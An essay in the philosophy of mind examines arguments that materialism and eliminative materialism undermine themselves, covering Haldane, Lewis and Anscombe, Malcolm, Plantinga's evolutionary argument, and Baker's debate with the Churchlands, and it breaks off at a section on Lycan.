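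## Haldane, Lewis and Plantinga: whether materially caused thoughts can be justified

Reductive materialists agree that people exist, think and hold beliefs, and they hold that all of this happens in the brain. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that if they are right, they have no reason to believe materialism. This self-undermining form of the charge doesn't require anyone to deny that beliefs exist, so it applies to many more materialists than just the eliminativists.

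### Haldane and the computing machine

Haldane, a physiologist, made the argument in "When I Am Dead", a short essay in his collection *Possible Worlds*. He had lost consciousness from blows, fever and anaesthetics, and he inferred that his mind depended on his brain and might well end with it. But he did not accept that matter wholly determines mind. If the motions of atoms settled everything he thought, his beliefs might be "sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically". He would then have no reason to suppose that any of them were true, including his belief that his brain was made of atoms. He compared holding such a view to sawing away the branch he was sitting on.

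Karl Popper, in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977), traces the idea to Epicurus, who remarked that anyone who thinks everything happens of necessity cannot criticise people who disagree, because on his own view they disagree of necessity. Popper also points out an error in Haldane's version, which assumes that if the laws of chemistry determine an opinion, the laws of logic do not. A computer obeys the laws of physics at every step and may still work in full accordance with the laws of logic. When a pocket calculator shows 63 for 9 times 7, an engineer can explain the display entirely by currents and switches, and 63 is still the right answer.

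Popper presents this counterexample as his own. Haldane retracted the argument in 1954, in a paper called "I Repent an Error", when electronic computers were no longer new. He had already abandoned its conclusion by 1940. In *Why I am a Materialist*, published that year, he recalled that he had once been a materialist in the laboratory and a vague sort of idealist outside it, partly because he could not see what guaranteed that a brain's thoughts were logical. He credited Engels, Lenin and the progress of science with solving his difficulties. One of his examples was that if you put an electrode on the auditory part of a cat's brain and connect it through an amplifier to a loudspeaker, you can hear the sounds that reach the cat. This is good evidence that events in a brain can match events outside it, but it does little to answer the worry about logic, because reproducing a sound doesn't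 involve drawing a conclusion. The computing machine is a better reply to that worry.

Popper did not think that the machine saved materialism, because people use a lot of logic to design computers. The materialist in his dialogue answers that natural selection and schooling have shaped brains in a similar way. Popper then asks what standard a computer falls short of when it makes a mistake. His answer is validity, since other computers and logic textbooks may contain mistakes too. An inference is valid if and only if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. Popper considered this an abstract standard, and he concluded that a materialist who denies that abstract things exist has no right to claim the support of rational argument, although her view may be true.

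This complaint is reasonable against someone who says that only physical things exist, but it would apply equally to her arithmetic and has little to do with minds. A materialist about the mind can accept numbers and rules of logic, in whatever sense mathematicians need them, and still hold that brains do all the inferring.

### Lewis's rule and Anscombe's reply

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist, used Haldane's argument against naturalism in *Miracles* (1947). Naturalism, as he defined it, is the view that nothing exists except Nature, a single interlocked system of events in space and time. Most materialists are naturalists in this sense.

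Lewis compared two explanations of why a man thinks a certain dog is dangerous. On the first, he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. On the second, a black dog bit him when he was a child, he has been afraid of black dogs ever since, and this dog is black. The second explanation makes us stop treating his opinion as evidence about the dog. Lewis drew a general rule from such cases and applied it to everyone:

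1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe, a young Catholic philosopher and student of Wittgenstein's, read a reply to Lewis's argument at the Oxford Socratic Club, of which he was president. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde 2011), she agreed with Lewis that naturalism was untenable but thought his argument was a faulty way to attack it.

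Her first distinction was between irrational and non-rational causes. Wishful thinking and party loyalty are irrational causes of belief, because we know from experience that they tend to produce unreasonable beliefs. The firing of a nerve cell is non-rational. It involves no reasoning, but nothing about it suggests that the beliefs it helps to produce will be unreasonable. Lewis's rule is plausible for irrational causes, but naturalism implies only that our thoughts have non-rational ones.

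Her second distinction was between the cause of a belief and its ground. If you ask why someone believes a theorem, you may want to know what caused the belief, or you may want the proof. A complete answer to the first question doesn't answer the second, so Lewis was wrong to think that a full causal explanation leaves no room for reasons. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh's *Critical Reread of a Debate* lists this confusion about "full" explanations as one of her three basic criticisms. She also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning is "really valid". We learn the word by telling valid arguments from invalid ones, which we do by examining the arguments, whatever was happening in the brains of the people who produced them.

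The first distinction seems decisive against the 1947 argument. The man's childhood fear discredits his opinion that the dog is dangerous because he would have feared the dog however gentle it was. If he relies on the muzzle instead, he probably would not have thought a gentle dog dangerous, since few people muzzle gentle dogs. Both beliefs may have entirely physical causes. Their justification depends on whether those causes vary with the facts, and physical causes can do so.

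The second distinction achieves less. Suppose Ann has read a proof that there is no largest prime number but believes the theorem only because a hypnotist told her to. The proof is sound and she could recite it, but her belief is unjustified because the proof plays no part in her holding it. A belief can therefore have both causes and good grounds without being justified. The grounds have to make some difference to what the person believes, and Lewis could still ask how they do that in a world of non-rational causes.

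### Lewis's second attempt

Lewis asked this question when *Miracles* came out in paperback in 1960. Smilde compared the two editions and found that Lewis had kept the first six paragraphs of the chapter and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. Lewis also removed the word "irrational", as Anscombe's criticism required, and changed the chapter's title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism".

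The new text starts from two senses of "because". We give a cause when we say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster, and a ground for our belief when we say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet. Lewis then asks what grounds have to do with the occurrence of a belief. If earlier events were enough to cause it, it would apparently have occurred with or without any grounds. He argues that one thought cannot cause another simply by being a ground for it, because then nobody could think "This is glass" without thinking of everything that follows from it. Lewis concludes that a thought must cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it, and that what we see to be so must itself determine our seeing it. He compares this with hearing, since I am not hearing anything if a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears.

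*Lewis on Naturalism*, a set of lecture notes, reconstructs the revised argument in roughly this way:

1. If anyone knows naturalism (or anything else) to be true, human inference is in general reasonable.
2. If the presence or absence of rational grounds has no causal influence on the inferences people draw, human inference is not in general reasonable.
3. If naturalism is true, rational grounds have no such influence.
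4. So if naturalism is true, nobody knows it.

The case of Ann and the hypnotist supports the second premise. The third is much less secure, and Lewis's own comparison counts against it. When I hear a bell, the bell shakes the air, the air moves my eardrum, and my eardrum sends impulses along a nerve to my brain. This explanation is as physical as the one that mentions the cold, but it includes the bell, and nobody thinks it shows that I am not hearing. A physical explanation of a belief can likewise include the thing the belief is about.

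Logic is a harder case, because the fact that A implies B has no physical effects. A materialist will probably say that a brain can respond to the form of a thought, as a calculator responds to the keys one presses, and that brains came to respond in ways that mostly reach conclusions that follow from their premises. The problem does not seem special to materialism, since someone who believes in immaterial minds also has to explain how an abstract relation between propositions leads a mind to accept one of them.

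Lewis denied that natural selection could have produced such a brain. He argued that selection improves a creature's responses, but that responding better to light brings it no closer to knowledge of light, which people gained by experiment and inference. Repeated experience, he said, might train a man to expect fire whenever he sees smoke, but it would equally train him to expect every swan to be white. Lewis is right that such an expectation is not an inference, but his examples do not show that a long series of changes could never turn creatures that only form expectations into creatures that can ask why smoke and fire go together.

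The revision also changed the argument's purpose. Smilde adopts Victor Reppert's distinction between using the argument to threaten the naturalist with scepticism and using it to seek the best explanation of a fact both sides accept, that people can reason. Lewis moved towards the second use. If a rival theory explains reasoning better, the naturalist has the worse theory, but she has not refuted herself.

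Anscombe thought the new chapter was a real improvement but still found much to criticise. In 1981 she wrote that Lewis had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined only by the thing known, and that "we haven't yet an answer" to his question about how grounds are connected with the occurrence of a belief. According to Lewisiana.nl's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'*, she and Lewis had each by then told Lewis's biographer Walter Hooper that they had won.

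### Malcolm's man on a ladder

Norman Malcolm, another student of Wittgenstein's, made a similar argument about intentions in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968). Mechanism, as he defined it, is the view that a neurophysiological theory could explain every movement of a human body, except those caused by outside forces, without mentioning anyone's desires or purposes. His argument runs roughly as follows.

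1. A man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. We ordinarily say that he climbs because he wants the hat and believes that climbing is the way to get it.
2. If mechanism is true, the state of his nervous system was sufficient for his limbs to move as they did.
3. So they would have moved in that way whether or not he had wanted the hat, and his wanting it does not explain the movement.
4. The two explanations could both hold if the principle linking wants to actions rested on the laws of neurophysiology. But it cannot rest on them. Those laws are contingent, whereas it is part of what wanting means that someone who wants a thing will, other things being equal, do what he believes necessary to get it.
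5. So if mechanism is true, nobody ever does anything intentionally.
6. Asserting something is doing something intentionally. So if anybody asserts mechanism, mechanism is false.

This argument has the form of the general self-refutation objection, with intentional action as the thing the theory supposedly rules out. The linking premise, that asserting requires an intention, is hard to fault, and a mechanist need not dispute it. But she never denied that people have intentions, so Malcolm has to show that her theory commits her to denying it, which the third and fourth steps are meant to do.

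Neither step looks strong. The motion of the molecules in a pan of boiling water is sufficient to scald my hand, but it does not follow that the water would have scalded me if it had been cold, because the molecules would then have been moving differently. In the same way, if wanting the hat is a state of the man's brain, then if he had not wanted it, his brain would have been in a different state and he would probably have stayed on the ground. As for the fourth step, poisons by definition tend to harm those who swallow them, but chemists can still discover how arsenic does it.

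The third step does raise a problem for someone who thinks that wants are entirely distinct from anything in the brain and that brain states are sufficient for all movement. She has to explain what the wants still contribute to movement. Jaegwon Kim later developed this into a general difficulty for views on which mental states depend on physical states without being identical with them. The difficulty is serious, but a reductive materialist avoids it by holding that the want and the brain state are the same thing.

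### Reasoning as a causal process

The neurophysiologist John Eccles gave a shorter argument, which he aimed at determinism. If determinism were true, he said, then a determinist's case for it would be only the automatic response of a nervous system that genes had built and conditioning had moulded, and this was no way to conduct a rational discussion. Patricia Churchland replied in "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (1981). Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, quotes her main point, that if determinism is correct, it does not follow that we do not reason. What follows is that our reasoning has causes. Eccles had assumed that causes and reasons exclude each other, and this was the very thing he had to prove. (She compared him to a vitalist who tells his opponents that they could not argue without a vital spirit.)

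Smith thinks Churchland misdescribed her opponents when she took them to hold that acting for a reason is uncaused behaviour. Someone who rejects determinism can grant that every free act has causes and deny only that those causes were sufficient to bring it about. Smith nevertheless accepts her criticism of Eccles and applies it to James Jordan, who had argued that if determinism is true, the conditions that fix our beliefs have "no assured congruence" with the merits of what we believe. A determinist can reply that the merits of an argument are often among the causes of our accepting it. Smith concludes that critics of determinism need an independent argument that it is incompatible with reasoning, and that nobody had produced one.

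Determinism is also something of a distraction here. Chance events in a brain, such as the atomic swerves Epicurus proposed, would not make its owner's beliefs any more reasonable. Jordan's phrase comes closer to the real issue, which is whether the kinds of causes a naturalist believes in would tend to give us true beliefs.

### Plantinga's thousand beliefs

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, has argued since 1993 that they would not. *The Self Defeat of Naturalism* points out that his target is broadly the same as Lewis's, the view that the basic parts of reality operate without purpose or design and that nothing exists independently of them. Plantinga objects to believing in evolution and naturalism together, not to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

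Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our cognitive faculties evolved in the way biologists describe, and R the claim that those faculties are reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs they produce are true. P(R | N & E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution. Plantinga argues as follows.

1. P(R | N & E) is low.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E, and sees that this probability is low, has a defeater for R, that is, a reason to give up believing R.
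3. A defeater for R is a defeater for everything her faculties have led her to believe, which includes N and E.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally accept N and E together.

Plantinga supports the second step with an example. If I learn that I have swallowed a drug that ruins the judgment of nearly everyone who takes it but leaves them feeling perfectly lucid, I should stop trusting my judgment, however lucid I feel. In many other cases a low probability is harmless. A lottery winner can reasonably believe the number on her ticket even though she knows that the odds against her were enormous. But she has no reason to distrust her eyes, and Plantinga thinks that a naturalist is more like the person who took the drug. If so, the argument depends mainly on its first premise.

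To support that premise, Plantinga argues that if materialism were true, a belief would be a structure in the brain with two sorts of property. It would have physical properties, such as the number of neurons involved and their firing rate, and a content, such as that there is a tiger behind the tree. The physical properties move the muscles. Natural selection favors creatures whose muscles move in the right ways, and on Plantinga's view it does so regardless of the content that comes with the movement. He concludes that we should treat any particular belief as about equally likely to be true or false.

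He then imagines a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a probability of one half of being true, and modestly counts its faculties as reliable if at least three quarters of those beliefs are true. If X is the number of true beliefs, the probability is

P(X ≥ 750) = [C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + ... + C(1000, 1000)] / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k beliefs are true. Plantinga says that the probability is less than 10⁻⁵⁸, and he is right. We would expect about 500 true beliefs, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 750 is nearly sixteen standard deviations too many.

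This tiny probability comes almost entirely from the two assumptions. If each belief had a probability of 0.8 of being true, the chance of at least 750 true ones would be above 99.9 percent. If the probability stayed at one half but all the beliefs were true or false together, the chance would be one half. Beliefs are certainly not independent, since thousands of them rely on the same pair of eyes. And one half is only a way of expressing ignorance. The question of how many steps it is to the river has far more wrong answers than right ones, so a creature that guessed would be right much less than half the time. If it is right much more often than that, something must connect its beliefs to the river.

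The usual reply to Plantinga is that selection for successful action supplies this connection. An animal that is wrong about where the water is will usually go thirsty. Plantinga answers that a false belief can produce the right behaviour if an odd enough desire accompanies it. His prehistoric man Paul runs away from a tiger because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the best way to do so. This saves Paul's life once, but people use the same beliefs with many different desires. If Paul thinks that running away is how one gets close to things in general, he will do badly when he wants berries. If he thinks this only about tigers, he will need another false belief that happens to suit an odd desire for every other danger he meets.

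Some false beliefs would be harmless however often someone acted on them. Plantinga suggests that a whole tribe might think everything is a witch, so that each time they believe "that witch has ripe fruit on it" they believe something false. This is possible, but the tribe still knows where the fruit is, and their mistaken theory about witches makes no difference to what they do.

Plantinga can also insist that a belief's content has no effect on behavior, so that the success of Paul's actions is no evidence of whether his beliefs are true. This is where the two sides really disagree. Many naturalists hold that what a brain state is about depends on what normally causes it and on what it enables the animal to do. If a state is about tigers partly because tigers tend to set it off, then its content is not independent of its usually being right about tigers, and one half is the wrong probability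 for the belief's being true. But this reply needs a workable theory of content, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

The appeal to natural selection also supports only some of our beliefs. Selection would favour true beliefs about food, predators and relatives, but our ancestors did not survive because they were right about the nature of reality. Lewis had already noticed this. He wrote that if we trust reasoning only as an aid to practice, we must give up theology and metaphysics, and naturalism with them, since naturalism is about as remote from practice as a theory can be. A naturalist can reply that people often use basic abilities to correct their own errors. Most of us have poor intuitions about how a falling object moves, but anyone who can measure and count can find out that those intuitions are wrong. This reply defends physics better than it defends naturalism, which adds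 to physics the claim that there is nothing else.

Lewis would object that the naturalist is using reason to show that reason is reliable. She is, but everyone must, including a theist who argues that God would not have given us defective minds. Lewis said that reason is our starting point and that we can neither attack nor defend it. A naturalist can agree and begin by trusting her faculties, as he does. What she then learns about their origin might still give her reason to stop trusting them, but Plantinga's calculation does not show that it does.

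### Neuroscience without believers

All these replies depend on claims about beliefs: that beliefs have causes, that the causes can vary with the facts, and that true beliefs are useful. An eliminative materialist denies that there are beliefs, and so cannot use any of these replies as they stand.

Nicholas Everitt, as Smith reports, tried to turn this into a dilemma for a materialist who denies that there are mental states instead of saying that they are physical. Everitt thought her only reason could be that any mental state would have to be non-physical. If she accepts that claim and has even one belief, something non-physical exists and her theory is false. If she gives the claim up, she has no reason to deny that there are mental states. Smith replies that she can accept the claim and still deny that there are any, just as one can say what a unicorn would be without believing that unicorns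 exist. Everitt's argument then depends on her having at least one belief, which she denies. More recent eliminativists also have a different rationale, that folk psychology is a false theory of what causes behaviour.

Michael Pitman's objection applies to that rationale. He does not think that eliminative materialism is self-refuting, but he argues that if it were true, it would remove the justification for the theories in cognitive neuroscience that people usually cite in its support. He points out that in the sciences of the mind, the mind is both what scientists study and the instrument they study it with. A psychologist who concludes that nobody has ever believed, remembered or judged anything therefore has to reconsider the experiment that led her to that conclusion. In a typical study of memory, she asks volunteers to press a key when they recognise a word, takes them to have understood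 her, and judges that the results favour one hypothesis over another. When she explains why she trusts the results, she has to refer to understanding and judgment at every stage.

This is more modest than the charge that eliminativism refutes itself, and harder to dismiss as begging the question, because it concerns what the eliminativist offers as evidence. It is not conclusive, because she can answer that something reliable was happening in the laboratory, whatever we should call it, and that a mature neuroscience will explain why it was reliable. Chemists kept many of the results that their predecessors had obtained while believing in phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. But those chemists could say that their predecessors had observed carefully and drawn a mistaken conclusion. The eliminativist needs some other way of saying that a laboratory was right to accept a result. Nobody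 has yet worked one out, so for now she relies on the credibility of neuroscience without an account of what justifies it.

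## Baker against the Churchlands: whether denying belief requires a belief

In *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1987) argued that if there are no beliefs, then nobody asserts a theory or rationally accepts one, and no theory is true or false, including eliminativism. Paul Churchland, one of the philosophers she criticised, expected a mature neuroscience to give us better terms for describing thought and speech. Whether it is reasonable to wait for those terms depends partly on how bad the present ones are.

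### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Churchland holds that folk psychology is a theory in much the same sense as physics. Physicists use numbers to attribute masses and velocities to bodies, and they state laws that hold for all numbers, such as this one (∀x means "for every x"):

∀x ∀f ∀m: if x has mass m and a net force f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.

We use propositions to attribute beliefs and desires to people, and we rely on laws that hold for all propositions:

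Anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, also believes that q, barring confusion or distraction.

The law of motion and the law of belief have the same form, except that the first depends on an arithmetical relation and the second on a logical one. If folk psychology is a theory, we may be wrong about beliefs even if we feel sure of them. Churchland compares this feeling to people's former certainty that they saw the sphere of the stars turn around them every day.

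He has three complaints about the theory. The first is that it explains very little. It doesn't help us understand why we sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness, how we recall the right memory in an instant, or how a fielder runs to where the ball will land. It does especially badly with learning. If learning consists in storing and rearranging propositional attitudes, we can't explain in those terms how an infant comes to have such attitudes, since handling them is one of the skills she has to learn.

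His second complaint is that the theory has hardly developed. People once explained storms by the sea's fury and thought the moon could be jealous. Over the last two or three thousand years we have gradually limited such explanations to humans and the higher animals, but Churchland thinks we use them hardly any better than Sophocles did. His third complaint is that physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of what people are and how they move, and beliefs have no visible place in it. He thinks this is the worst of the three failings, and compares the theory's position to how alchemy must have looked when modern chemistry was taking shape.

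These are fair reasons for calling folk psychology incomplete, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders point out that a theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being radically false. Cooks' rules for making dough are probably as old as Sophocles and leave out the chemistry of yeast, but that is no reason to doubt that dough exists. The defenders also deny that folk psychology has stagnated, because it has inspired a good deal of productive research in scientific psychology. Churchland concluded only that folk psychology was a serious candidate for elimination.

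Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, reply instead that beliefs need not correspond to anything in particular that neuroscientists find, because many mechanisms could do what beliefs do. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have saved his theory in the same way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. Once chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to reflect light, to melt when heated and to combine with other things in the same state. Alchemy would then have been more or less right, which suggests to Churchland that this sort of defence is too easy.

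### The simple argument, and what Baker added

Victor Reppert, in *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* (2006), gives the following argument as an example of how a critic should not proceed:

1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
3. So her denial of beliefs commits her to the existence of beliefs.
4. So eliminativism is incoherent.

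The problem is the word "sincerely" in the first step. To say something sincerely is to say what one believes, so anyone who accepts that step has already granted that there is a belief. An eliminativist expects neuroscientists to discover states that have the effects we now attribute to beliefs, and she can say instead that she spoke because she was in one of those states. (Reppert complains that eliminativists never make clear whether they would keep the notion of sincerity or replace it too.) The fourth step is too strong in any case, since the existence of a single belief would make eliminativism false but not incoherent.

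In Reppert's view, Baker was the first critic to take the promise of successors into account. She held that nobody can reduce belief, meaning and the like to anything that does not already involve content, and that we cannot do without them. Churchland also doubted that anyone would manage the reduction, but he took this as a reason to drop beliefs, while Baker concluded that beliefs need no foundation in physical science. In her chapter "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide", she argued that someone who denies that there are beliefs also loses rational acceptability, assertion, and truth and falsity.

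Rational acceptability is the most obvious loss. By itself it would make eliminativism only self-undermining, as in Swinburne's argument.

An eliminativist may say that she uses the concept of belief only for the sake of argument, as a mathematician supposes there is a largest prime to prove there isn't one. But Churchland doesn't derive a contradiction from folk psychology the way the mathematician does from her supposition. He argues that folk psychology explains too little and fits badly with neuroscience, and somebody has to weigh these considerations and find them convincing.

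Churchland's better reply is that good and bad thinking existed before language did. Infants and animals learn, and some learn better than others. The human brain masters language as one skill among many, and evolution shaped it mostly for other purposes. So the basic standards of good thinking may not apply to anything in the form of a sentence, and neuroscientists may one day state them in different terms. This is possible, but Churchland's paper consists of sentences, and we would still like to know by what standard they make a good case.

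Assertion is harder to replace. When a woman says "The bridge is closed", her throat makes a noise, as it does when she coughs. We ordinarily explain the difference by saying that with the words, unlike the cough, she expresses a belief, or at least tries to give her listener one. Baker asks for an account of assertion that does not mention the content of anyone's mental states, and she says, as *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* reports, that it must do the following:

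- distinguish assertions from the other noises people make;
- distinguish asserting one thing, such as that the bridge is closed, from asserting another, such as that it is open;
- leave room for a difference between sincere assertion and lying.

Without such an account, there may be no true or false statements either. A crack in a wall that happens to look like the word "closed" is neither true nor false, because nobody has said anything with it. Suppose that people's words have meaning only because people have thoughts and intentions. If people have neither, their words are as meaningless as the crack, and "There are no beliefs" isn't true even if there are no beliefs. This would be more damaging than the loss of rational acceptability, because nobody could ever state eliminativism truly. But the argument works only if words do depend on thoughts and intentions for their meaning.

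### The vitalist's argument

Churchland answered an argument of this sort in 1981, six years before Baker's book appeared. In the version he had heard, the statement of eliminativism is just a string of marks or noises unless it expresses a belief, an intention to communicate and a knowledge of grammar. If eliminativism is true, no such states exist, so the statement is meaningless and therefore not true.

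He replied with a parody that he owed to Patricia Churchland, who also used it against Eccles. In the seventeenth century, people think that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a substance called vital spirit. Someone denies that vital spirit exists. A vitalist answers that this denial refutes itself, because if it is true, the speaker has no vital spirit, so he must be dead and the noises he makes mean nothing.

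Set out step by step, the two arguments look like this:

| Step | The vitalist's argument | The critic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone states that there is no vital spirit. | Someone states that there are no beliefs. |
| 2 | Nobody states anything unless she is alive. | Nobody states anything unless she means something by her words. |
| 3 | Nobody is alive unless she has vital spirit. | Nobody means anything by her words unless she has beliefs. |
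| 4 | If the statement is true, the speaker has no vital spirit. | If the statement is true, the speaker has no beliefs. |
| 5 | So if it is true, she is dead and has stated nothing. | So if it is true, her words mean nothing and she has stated nothing. |
| 6 | But she has stated it, so it is not true. | But she has stated it, so it is not true. |

Both arguments are valid, and hardly anyone would dispute steps 1, 2 and 4. Churchland thinks step 3 begs the question in each. There the vitalist relies on his own theory of life, which his opponent rejects, and the critic relies on a theory of meaning that assumes folk psychology.

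He also makes a general point about arguments that reduce a view to absurdity. Consider these three statements:

- T: There are no beliefs.
- M: Nobody means anything by her words unless she has beliefs.
- S: Somebody means something by the words "There are no beliefs".

They cannot all be true, because T and M together imply that nobody means anything by any words. Logic does not determine which to give up. The critic gives up T, while Churchland gives up M because he thinks his complaints about folk psychology are independent grounds for doing so.

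A critic may answer that the parody is unfair because vital spirit was a hypothesis about life, whereas meaning something consists partly in having beliefs. Churchland would probably reject this distinction. On his view, words such as "belief" get their meaning from the laws in which they occur, and none of those laws is true by definition. A vitalist could also have believed that being alive consists partly in having vital spirit.

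### Whether every such argument begs the question

Several philosophers took Churchland's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Andrew Cling (1989) and William Ramsey (1991) among those who agreed that the critics beg the question. (Michael Devitt made the same complaint about a related argument concerning meaning.)

Reppert replied in 1992 that not every argument of this kind begs the question. He must be right, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one of its premises. If using a premise that an opponent rejects were enough to beg the question, nobody could fairly use a valid argument against someone who disagreed with its conclusion.

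Smith makes a similar point about the parody. He thinks it draws attention to one undefended premise in the vitalist's argument but does not discredit arguments of that type. Someone who asserted that nothing exists would plainly refute himself, because his assertion would itself exist.

Ramsey also had the more interesting thesis that the self-refutation charge reduces to other objections to eliminativism. To see why someone might think so, suppose we ask the critic why nobody could mean anything without having beliefs. If she says that we have no other explanation of how people mean things, she is arguing that folk psychology is the best theory we have. If she says that she is directly aware of her beliefs when she speaks, she is appealing to introspection. Both are respectable objections, but neither depends on the eliminativist having asserted anything.

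Jim Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, argues that Ramsey's reply and the Churchlands' reply both fail. He holds that nobody can argue for eliminativism, or even contemplate it in silence, without first using the categories eliminativists reject. This extends the charge from speech to thought, so an eliminativist could not answer it just by giving a new account of public assertion. She would still have to consider her own theory, and considering a theory looks like an attitude to a proposition.

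But having to start with a set of categories doesn't commit anyone to keeping them. Astronomers recorded the times of sunrise long before they knew that the earth turns, and "the sun rose", taken literally, implies that the sun moved. They could later restate all those records in terms of the earth's rotation. Churchland's paper contains phrases such as "I hope" and "we may expect", and he can say that these too have yet to be restated. Slagle is right only if that restatement is impossible, though Churchland, unlike the astronomers, can't yet produce it.

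### Whether there is another account of assertion

Anyone can tell a live dog from a dead one without a theory of life, because the live one breathes, keeps warm and moves. Vital spirit was therefore only a hypothesis about what caused these signs of life, and biologists could later explain breathing, warmth and growth by chemistry instead. Smith thinks the vitalist's argument fails because its premise is challenged by a rival, non-vitalist research programme.

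Churchland sets the parody at a time when, he says, people had no significant awareness of real alternatives to vital spirit. This setting helps him show that one can coherently deny that something exists without having a replacement for it. The vitalist's argument was bad even then, because his opponent was alive and was right, although nobody could yet explain how a body lives without a spirit. But it became reasonable to be confident that there was no vital spirit only as people found out how bodies work.

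The question is then whether we can recognise and explain assertions without mentioning beliefs. We can do at least part of this. A listener can usually tell an assertion from a cough by its grammatical form and the occasion. Assertions also have consequences for the speaker. If you tell me that the bridge is closed, and I drive ten miles out of my way and then learn that it was open, I will hold you responsible, which I would not do if you had only coughed. An eliminativist might be able to base much of an account of assertion on such practices.

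She has more difficulty with lying. An honest speaker and a liar may say the same sentence on the same occasion, and other people may hold them to it in the same way. They apparently differ in what each takes to be true.

In 1981 Churchland suggested that the sentences a speaker would assent to might be one-dimensional projections of brain states that have four or five dimensions, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Each sentence would carry some information about the brain state but leave most of it out. He admitted that this was only the form of a theory, without the substance. He also imagined people giving up sentences for a system of communication in which nothing is true or false. He later compared brain states to maps, which can fit the world better or worse without being made of anything like sentences.

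A defender of Churchland whom Reppert quotes applied this idea to lying. To lie, he said, is to assert something one knows to be false, and knowledge can be a property of inner states that represent the world as a map does. Suppose a boy tells his mother the biscuit tin is empty, then goes straight to it and reaches in as soon as she leaves the room. His words conflict with the inner map that guides his hand. This gives the eliminativist at least the beginning of an account of lying.

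But his words and his map can conflict only if the words mean that there are no biscuits in the tin and the map represents the tin as having biscuits in it. *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* turns this requirement into a dilemma. If some state of a person picks out a proposition well enough for us to tell whether she is asserting it, then she has a belief, even if nothing in her brain is like a sentence. If none of her states pick out propositions, then nothing in her can do what Baker requires of a successor.

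Churchland's defender, who had studied leeches for his doctorate, replied that it is far from obvious that the content of a street map of San Diego consists of propositions. He added that a leech's nervous system contains a map of where something has touched its skin. The leech uses this map to guide its movements, and the map can be more or less accurate, but we do not usually say the leech believes something has touched its left side.

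The leech shows that a creature can represent things accurately without having beliefs. But leeches don't assert anything, and Baker asked for an account of assertion. To explain the boy as well, a theory would have to include states that are about particular things (such as a tin and its contents), can be mistaken, combine with other states to guide what he does, and may or may not agree with what he says. Most people will say that a theory with all of this explains what beliefs are.

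Churchland might object that this is the alchemist's trick again, since we are calling something a belief merely because it does what we thought beliefs did. He could add that folk psychology also requires a belief to be structured like a sentence, and that nothing in the brain is. But ordinary people probably have no opinion about the structure of their brain states. Daniel Dennett thought it curious to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for holding that we think in sentence-like symbols.

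Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more serious attempt to do without beliefs in 1990. They considered certain artificial neural networks that store all their information together, spread over the whole network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no separate structure in such a network represents one particular fact and has its own effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like this, nothing in us is a belief that dogs have fur, as distinct from everything else we have learned. Some critics replied that a sufficiently sophisticated analysis can pick out the stored items, and others that folk psychology never required separate structures. In any case, the proposal concerns what is inside a speaker's head when she answers a question, and we would still need to explain what makes her answer an assertion about dogs.

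Slagle and Serdal Tümkaya ran into the same difficulty in a recent exchange, published in a single journal issue. In *Against Slagle's Reading of Eliminative Materialism on Self-Defeating*, Tümkaya (2023) defended eliminativism as a method for studying the mind and not a settled conclusion, so that the finished science may well retain some folk concepts. In *Against 'Against Slagle's Reading'*, Slagle (2022) agreed that a method does not defeat itself, but added that it does not threaten folk psychology either. If the eliminativist ends up accommodating the propositional attitudes or translating them into new terms, he said, her view is no different from less extreme kinds of materialism.

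This suggests that eliminativists will have trouble replacing belief, because any successor that meets Baker's conditions may turn out to be belief under another name. But nobody has shown that replacing it is impossible. Some future account might explain why people say what they do, and when they are lying, using states so unlike beliefs that we would not want to call them beliefs. If eliminativism were incoherent, we could rule out such an account now, without waiting for neuroscience, but Baker's conditions do not allow us to do that. They specify what eliminativists have to explain, and eliminativists have not yet explained it.

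The critic of vitalism could describe his experiments, and say why they supported him, without an account of what life is, but the eliminativist needs her missing account to say what she has claimed and why anyone should accept it. This is a good reason to remain unconvinced by her, even if her theory is true.

### Granny's beer

Lycan calls the self-refutation charge hopeless and thinks critics should give it up. He accepts that eliminativism is coherent and that folk psychology is a theory, but he thinks no philosophical argument for eliminativism could succeed. He takes his method from G. E. Moore, who pointed out that he had hands in answer to philosophers who denied that material objects exist.

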